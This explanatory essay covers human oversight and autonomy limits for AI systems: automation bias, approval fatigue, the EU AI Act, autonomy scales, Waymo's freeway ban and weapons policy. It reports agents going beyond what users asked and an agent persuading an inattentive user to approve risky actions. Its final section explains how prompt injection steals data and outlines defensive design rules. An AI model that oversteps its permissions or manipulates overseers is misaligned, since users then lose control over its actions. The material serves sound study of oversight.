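In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi argues that no AI company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge. He thinks every alternative to handing control to AI is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. He also discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep them below a dangerous level of capability. This would require a limit on the speed of progress, and thezvi notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

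## Whether human review keeps the decision with people

Most schemes for limiting AI systems rely on a person who approves the system's proposals or can overrule its actions. In the benefits office, that person is the caseworker who signs the refusals. Her signature protects claimants only if she would notice a wrong refusal and could stop it, and experiments suggest that people in her position often miss such errors.

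### In the loop, on the loop and in control

A system has a human in the loop if its output takes effect only once a person approves it, and a human on the loop if it goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. For example, a benefits assistant that only recommends refusals has a human in the loop, while one that decides unless overruled has a human on the loop. In either role, the person can lack any real influence on the result.

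The term "meaningful human control" refers to people's actual influence over a system's decisions. British arms campaigners popularised it in 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons, because a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer recommends it takes part in the decision but hardly controls it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands it and accepts responsibility for its effects.

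If the assistant refuses a claim because a form arrived late, although the file shows that the claimant was in hospital, it has ignored a reason that matters, and a caseworker's signature doesn't change that. A simple program that applies an income limit exactly as parliament wrote it might satisfy both conditions even if nobody checks individual cases.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a more practical test. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, such as by preventing harm. An office can measure this by comparing results with and without the reviewer.

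### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. If any one is missing, the other three may not help much.

A caseworker who sees only the assistant's summary can't tell what it left out, so she needs the documents and the grounds for the recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adds that a welfare system should alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns against assuming that a system will detect the cases it can't handle.

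The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight, and breaks after demanding decisions.

A reviewer should be able to decide the case without the system. This ability can fade with disuse, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the monitoring work they do worst. The checklist therefore suggests testing staff regularly without the system's help.

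Staff may hesitate to overrule a system if they expect to be blamed if it later proves right. The checklist calls for a formal right to halt the whole system without reprisal. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

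*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also requires the reviewer to have suitable intentions, a condition that official lists tend to omit. A caseworker whose bonus depends on closing files may have the information, time, competence and authority she needs and still sign whatever she receives.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In most experiments on it, researchers give people some wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

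*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants first made an identification themselves, then saw AI advice and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

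*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with 25% as the threshold that mattered. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts moved their estimate across that threshold on the AI's advice 67 times. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a right answer 38 times, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

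The 38 harmful reversals are about 7% of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of its wrong advice. They had also committed to their own answer first, which probably helped them. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

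Critics of this research can point out that many participants have no reason to care whether their decisions are right. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and often gave them tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when specialists did tasks close to their real work.

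However, caseworkers with a queue may want to finish quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort.

Professional experience doesn't guarantee that reviewers will spot an unfair system either. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and they followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected their decisions. Making the AI fair therefore helped applicants more than having a person review a biased one.

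### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests for permission. The best field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

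A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review carefully, because most commands are harmless. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. They seem to read a plan, which describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, more carefully than yet another technical command.

Anthropic also measured what reviewers miss. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers refused only six that the checker allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

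Anthropic sells the product and was justifying its decision to remove most approval requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, in the earlier test, the checker let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says the checker is no replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

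People outside the software industry may be more alert, but they miss a lot too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and spending. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to rule on every action approved these seven 40% of the time, taking about eight seconds per decision. They may have wanted some of the extras. Thirty of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which is hardly a failure of oversight. But 12 of the 34 let it read private messages that the task didn't require.

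Approval requests can also be too unclear for anyone to answer well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

Experienced programmers seem to move from approving each of an AI's actions to monitoring its work and stepping in when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. But users most often interrupted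 to supply missing information or corrections, or to stop a slow or excessive run, so the figures don't show how often they caught something dangerous.

### Green's critique

Weak review can do harm by making a bad system look safe. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which he revised in 2022 and which examines 41 such policies. His argument has five steps:

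1. Governments allow agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies ask, such as recognising when the algorithm is wrong.
3. So the condition doesn't remove the risk that led governments to impose it.
4. But it reassures the public, and lets agencies and suppliers shift blame to the person who signed.
5. So these policies legitimise flawed systems without fixing them.

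Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. Green has not softened his position since. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases and little time.

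The most direct reply is that the second step is too strong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the evidence as mixed and treats effectiveness as something an organisation can design for. The finding that specialists show weaker bias supports this. Green can accept this reply, since he asks agencies to prove that their reviewers are effective. The remaining dispute is over who must prove whether review is effective, and it seems fair to ask this of the office, which chose the system and holds the data.

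Defenders also say that a claimant is better off with a tired reviewer than with none. This is probably true once the office has installed the assistant. Green is concerned with the earlier decision to adopt it, because the promise of human review may persuade parliament to accept a system it would otherwise reject. Whether his critique holds in a particular case therefore depends on what the government would have done without that promise.

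Others value human review for more than accuracy. They think a person in trouble is owed a hearing from someone who can understand her. That is a good reason to let her speak to a caseworker, but it doesn't support a three-minute check by someone who never contacts her.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, a category that includes those public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

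- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system, here the benefits office, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

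These rules cover information, competence and authority fairly well. Time is the weak point, since neither article limits the number of cases per reviewer. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, because people can know about a bias and still have it. (The GDPR asks a different question, whether a decision is solely automated.)

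Green's critique applies only in part to Article 14, which treats human oversight as one safeguard among several. Oversight is aimed especially at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. As the Act is written, human approval therefore doesn't make up for a system's failure to meet those requirements.

Article 14 sets its strictest rule for systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

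### A worked example

Suppose the benefits assistant handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 2% of them wrong, or 200. If caseworkers spend three minutes reviewing each case, the reviews take 500 hours a month, the working time of three or four full-time staff.

| | Attentive reviewers | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 120 | 20 |
| Errors that stand | 80 | 180 |
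| Review time per error caught | about 4 hours | 25 hours |
| Decisions approved unchanged | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The office can't easily tell from its own records which kind of reviewer it has, because the approval rates differ by only one percentage point. A caseworker comes across an error once in 50 cases, or about every two and a half hours, and it's hard to stay alert for something so rare.

The table assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn just 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, they add 98 errors. The total would then be 178 errors with attentive reviewers and 278 with tired ones, compared with 200 without review.

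### Comparing the remedies

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones and sending only the rest to a person, based on how much damage an error would do and whether anyone can undo it. With the same 500 hours, caseworkers could spend 20 minutes on each of 1,500 cases. If those cases contained 150 of the 200 errors and reviewers caught 80% of them, they would find 120, as many as attentive reviewers find by checking everything. But someone has to know where the errors are likely to be, and the 50 errors in the other cases would go uncorrected.

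Reviewing fewer requests does not necessarily improve people's decisions. Yan had a second group answer only the 10 requests that an automated reviewer passed on, and they approved 46% of the unrequested actions, no better than the group that answered all 18. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, but chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were shown. Yan assigned some of this group's participants separately, so its results are harder to compare with the others. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

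The content of approval requests may matter as much as their number. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust, and suggests showing in each request whether the user can undo the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing what a series of actions adds up to, since each step can look harmless alone.

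Reviewers can check a sample of decisions, and the EDPS gives 10% as an example. In the benefits office, that would be 1,000 cases with about 20 of the 200 errors, so most errors would remain. Sampling is more useful for estimating the error rate and finding common causes, such as a payslip format that the assistant misreads. The EDPS also suggests planting errors to test reviewers. If caseworkers catch only five of 50 planted errors, the office knows that its review misses most errors. It must remove the planted errors before they affect a claimant.

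Delaying an action helps when the action is hard to undo and someone will use the time. If the office tells the claimant that her payments are due to stop, she will often use the time to respond, because she knows that her second job ended in March. A delay without notice achieves little, and delaying an approved payment is itself harmful.

An appeal lets the person with the strongest reason to check a decision do so, but few people appeal against an overpayment, and some are too ill or frightened to challenge a refusal. If 90 of the 180 errors that tired reviewers leave uncorrected are wrong refusals, and a third of those claimants appeal successfully, appeals correct 30 errors.

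**Deciding before seeing the advice.** *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is the best-studied remedy for over-reliance and does reduce it, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. At 15 minutes a case, deciding every case first would take 2,500 hours a month, so the assistant would save the office little. The method makes more sense for samples and for the most serious decisions, such as stopping a family's entire income.

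The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions. Two attentive reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, at twice the cost. Two tired reviewers who each catch 10% would together catch 19%. These figures are optimistic because they assume the reviewers' errors are independent, and two people who read the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake.

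None of these remedies makes up for a poor system. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly shouldn't be used until its developers have fixed it. Halving the assistant's error rate to 1% would leave 100 errors even without review, fewer than the 180 that tired reviewers leave after 500 hours of work.

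## How independently an AI system may act

A caseworker can review a refusal only if the AI benefits assistant waits for her before it stops the payments. Whether it has to wait is a question of action autonomy, which the office has to settle separately from who decides the claim.

### Deciding without acting, and acting without deciding

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank patients for the next available kidney. If the surgeons always follow the ranking, the software largely determines who gets the organ, although it can't book an operating theatre. In the same hospital, a pharmacy robot fills prescriptions all night with nobody in the room. It acts independently, but doctors chose every drug and dose.

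Patients have good reason to ask who wrote the ranking rules and how to appeal a low ranking. For the robot, the hospital needs a second check of the labels and someone to call when a tray jams.

### Seven things to limit

An office can loosen or tighten at least seven parts of an AI system's autonomy separately, though people often talk about autonomy as a single setting.

| Part | Tight limit on the benefits assistant | Loose limit |
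|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | A caseworker opens each task | The assistant starts whenever a payslip arrives |
| Approving steps | She approves every letter and payment | It asks only when it can't continue |
| Reversibility | It writes drafts that she can delete | It sends letters and money out of the office |
| Reach | One claimant's file | Every account in the payment system |
| Duration | It stops after ten minutes and reports | It works for weeks until the task is finished |
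| Spending | €50 a day in total | Any sum that a claim seems to justify |
| Delegation | It may not use other agents | It may pass tasks to any agent it finds |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effects on the claimant as well as on the database. The office can restart a stopped payment in a minute, but this won't help her much if she has already lost her flat.

Duration matters because uncorrected errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing 100. Spending limits need a total as well as a maximum per payment, since an agent that may spend €50 at a time can spend €50,000 in 1,000 payments. Delegation can undo all the other limits if the agent passes a task to another agent with wider access. A sensible rule would give the second agent no wider access than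 the first and count their spending together.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, which is similar to reach. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy and low agency. Another agent may have dozens of tools but ask its user before using any of them.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that sets separate limits on different agent actions. By default, its agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter the agents' own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has switched off approval for routine commands.

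Popular products give users less choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that most relied on frequent requests for approval. ChatGPT asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any of them in advance. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offered automatic review, but only for all the tools in a session at once, so users could not hand over routine checks and keep the risky ones for themselves.

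### How scales of autonomy developed

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale, a ten-level one, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person agrees, or gives the person a limited time to veto it. At higher levels, the computer acts first and reports afterwards, or reports only if it chooses to. At the highest level, it ignores the person entirely. The scale mixes decision-making power with action autonomy, because its lower levels mostly concern who chooses and its upper levels concern who acts and whether the person is told.

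Car makers and regulators use J3016, a scale of driving automation that the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014. It runs from level 0, where the driver does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, and can bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

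J3016 pairs these levels with an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and speeds the maker designed the system for. Two level 4 cars can therefore have very different permissions if one drives around a business park and the other around Los Angeles.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted the driving scale to AI agents in 2025. *Defining AI Agents* groups their version with scales based on how well an agent performs its task. Other scales are based on the agent's role or the role left to its user.

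### The user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they imagine an agent that is asked for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the way the agent works with the user changes.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
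|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms, and summarises reports or completes code on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its own share, such as reading reports | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, changes the agent's work and takes over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but can't take over |
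| 4. Approver | Follows its own plan, and asks only for passwords, for sign-off or when it gets stuck | Chooses in advance which actions need approval, then says yes or no |
| 5. Observer | Writes the whole report and finds its own way around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

Level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and people who want to learn a skill. Level 2 makes sense when an agent is unreliable at part of a task or people value doing that part themselves. Level 3 works best when the user has knowledge the agent lacks and the agent asks for it at the right time. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for tasks with many small, low-stakes choices. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but say it could be justified in a sealed simulation, or where the material is so complex that a person's involvement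 would add errors.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas at level 4 it proposes bullet points and asks the user to approve them. The experiments on approval fatigue suggest that many users would do so without much thought. Feng and colleagues share this concern and add that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

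The definition of a user also includes other AI agents. If one agent starts a task and approves another's steps, the second agent is at level 4 even if no person has looked at anything. A rule requiring "level 4 or below" would therefore also have to require a human approver.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent won't exceed a particular level. The outside body would then run its own tests and issue a certificate if the results support the developer's case.

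The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who gave the agent a tool for changing databases would have to renew the certificate. Other developers could check the certificate before connecting their own agents, which would help them avoid, for example, a team of level 1 agents that all wait for instructions.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". Testers first have the agent do a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, they rate it at level 5. If it fails, they let a user help it more at each step, first by approving or rejecting its actions, then by giving advice, and so on, until it passes. The more help it needs, the lower its level.

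This test might not distinguish a weak agent from a restrained one. An agent that always stops for approval would fail when left alone, so the test would correctly give it a lower level. But a clumsy agent that never asks anyone might also fail alone and pass with a lot of help. It could then get a level 2 certificate, although nothing would stop it from acting by itself. To avoid this, testers would also have to check what the agent does when nobody answers its questions.

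Certification would also need much more evidence than developers now publish. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents at level 2 or above and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of the 30.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, ordinary code determines what happens to the model's output. At the second level, the model chooses between paths in the program, at the third it picks tools, and at the fourth it determines how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

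Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed research and product marketing for 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. For each value, they asked what happens as people hand over more control to AI systems. They found that efficiency could improve or suffer, but the risks to privacy, security and safety increased.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose the top level, full autonomy, because it removes a protection that the lower levels keep. When developers control the code an agent can use, they can prevent some harms in advance, for instance by blocking communication with strangers. An agent that writes and runs its own code can act in ways nobody foresaw, perhaps bypassing the guardrail itself. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against this risk, so they recommend semi-autonomous systems over which people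 keep some control.

They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the mistake. This is a strong reason to keep nuclear launches under human control, but a weaker reason to keep AI agents in general under such control, because few of them can do anything so destructive.

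What the ban on fully autonomous agents proposed by Mitchell and colleagues would cover depends on which of their definitions is used. Their table of levels counts an agent as fully autonomous if its model creates and runs new code. Coding agents do this routinely, so the ban would cover widely used products. Elsewhere, they describe fully autonomous systems as running their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent that can't leave one project folder would be allowed. This narrower ban is easier to defend but forbids much less.

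A flat limit also ignores the other parts of autonomy. An agent that writes its own code in a sealed simulation may be safer than one that asks a tired engineer before each change to a power grid. Several frameworks therefore set the permitted level of autonomy according to risk. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its argument.

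Others hope that fully independent systems could solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a system with general, human-level abilities should remain under some human control.

The two positions are closer than the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper suggests. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to say no when a system goes wrong, and Anthropic wants them to be able to intervene. The two could still disagree about how much a person must see and how quickly she must be able to act, since an off-switch gives little protection if the agent has emptied the account before she reaches it.

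### How much independence users grant

Anthropic has measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median in early 2026 was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic thinks new users and a return to more routine work after the holidays may explain the decline.

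Time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do more in a minute. But among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares its figures with those of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured how difficult the tasks were, not how long the model spent on them. Even if people do give models less autonomy than they could handle, users aren't necessarily too cautious. They may know that a mistake would have serious consequences,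 or want to understand the code they will have to maintain.

Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Both figures may be too high, because Claude tended to classify actions as involving a person when they did not. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) seemed irreversible.

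People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex, so there was less supervision where mistakes are probably harder to spot. However, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

A task's autonomy often didn't match its risk. On scales from 1 to 10, sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8.

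Anthropic collected these figures before it made automatic checking the default in Claude Code, so users probably approve fewer steps now. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) analysed about 175 answers from developers on what would make them give an agent more freedom. Reliable work was the most common request, in 66% of answers, but 59% asked for an agent that is bounded, observable or reversible. One developer wanted to be sure that "every change could be cleanly reverted".

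### Driverless cars within a boundary

Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. A passenger starts each trip, and the car then makes every turn without anyone's approval. This is level 4 under J3016, because the cars drive only in areas Waymo has chosen.

Waymo's driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to company figures cited in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Fortune reported in November 2026 that the 82% figure is based on more than 270 million driverless miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The rate is the better guide to whether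 the cars should be allowed, because human drivers would otherwise have driven many of the miles that Waymo's cars cover.

An AI system's excellent average performance can hide a serious weakness in one situation. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the cars returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

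After incidents in construction zones in which nobody was hurt, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists earlier trouble with flooded streets and a recall of about 3,000 cars in December 2025, after some had passed school buses displaying flashing red lights. At the end of November 2026, Carscoops reported two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

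The ban restricted only where the cars may drive without supervision. They still drive unsupervised on city streets, and Waymo can test them on freeways outside California with a specialist behind the wheel. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, welcomes the ban as a firmer response than earlier ones. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says that the cars are still safer than human drivers according to the data, but that they often can't understand context.

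A boundary of this kind has to use features that the car or the regulator can recognise. "No closed construction zones" would be the most precise rule, but the cars' mistake was failing to recognise these zones. "No freeways" is easy to obey and to check, but it excludes many safe miles and does not cover roadworks on city streets. The three cars in one closure also show that a fleet differs from human drivers, because cars running the same software may all misread a barrier in the same way.

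### Weapons and "appropriate" human judgment

A weapon that finds and attacks its own targets combines action autonomy with decision-making power, because choosing a target is a decision about what happens to someone. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Some missiles that steer themselves after launch are in this category because a person chose their targets. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

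The directive required designers to make sure that the people commanding and operating a weapon could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it used force, but it did not require a person to approve each shot. Weapons also had to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they could not, they had to end the attack or ask the operator.

Three senior officials had to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three had to approve them again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt, as were supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, which may leave no time for a person to approve the attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

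The directive never defined "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to resolve an ambiguity in the 2012 version. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the US position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

American officials defend the flexibility by saying that the right amount of judgment differs between weapons. This is reasonable for weapons as different as a ship's missile defence and a drone that hunts people. The harder question is when someone has to exercise that judgment. A commander may decide in the morning that a drone can attack any tank in a valley until noon. She has judged the area, the time and the type of target, but not the particular tank, whose crew may be trying to surrender. Critics of autonomous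 weapons want a person to judge each attack, but under the directive her earlier judgment could be enough.

American policy has since moved towards more independence for AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance approved in April 2026. Under the guidance, the military would move from systems in which a person starts the action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. In June, while the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days.

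Someone must also check that a weapon stays within its limits on time, area and targets once it is in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, asked officials about ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

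## How permissions can be graded

An AI system can stay within sensible limits on data access, decision-making power and action autonomy and still do harm because of how its permissions combine. Graders therefore need to consider its grades on all three criteria together, as a permission profile.

### When permissions are dangerous only together

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that no agent should have three features at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have created, including an ordinary incoming email.

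The attack works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one text, and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from others in that text. An attacker can't steal private data this way if the agent has no access to any, reads nothing from strangers, or has no outside channel through which to send it. The outside channel is hard to close completely, because even a link that the user clicks can carry data out.

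Suppliers have fixed many products with this flaw, usually by closing the outside channel. They can't help a user who connects one company's mail tool to another company's web tool, because the user creates the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule and widens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

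- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check. For example, a travel assistant that reads the web and knows its user's private details has to ask before it books anything. A research assistant that visits any website and fills in forms runs in a browser without its user's logins.

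Willison welcomed the rule because his trifecta covers only the theft of data, while a manipulated agent can also delete files or send money. But in his series *Prompt injection* (2025) he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", since an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the property about sensitive access covers every system that matters for the user's security, so an agent without it can only change unimportant things, for instance in a sealed test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

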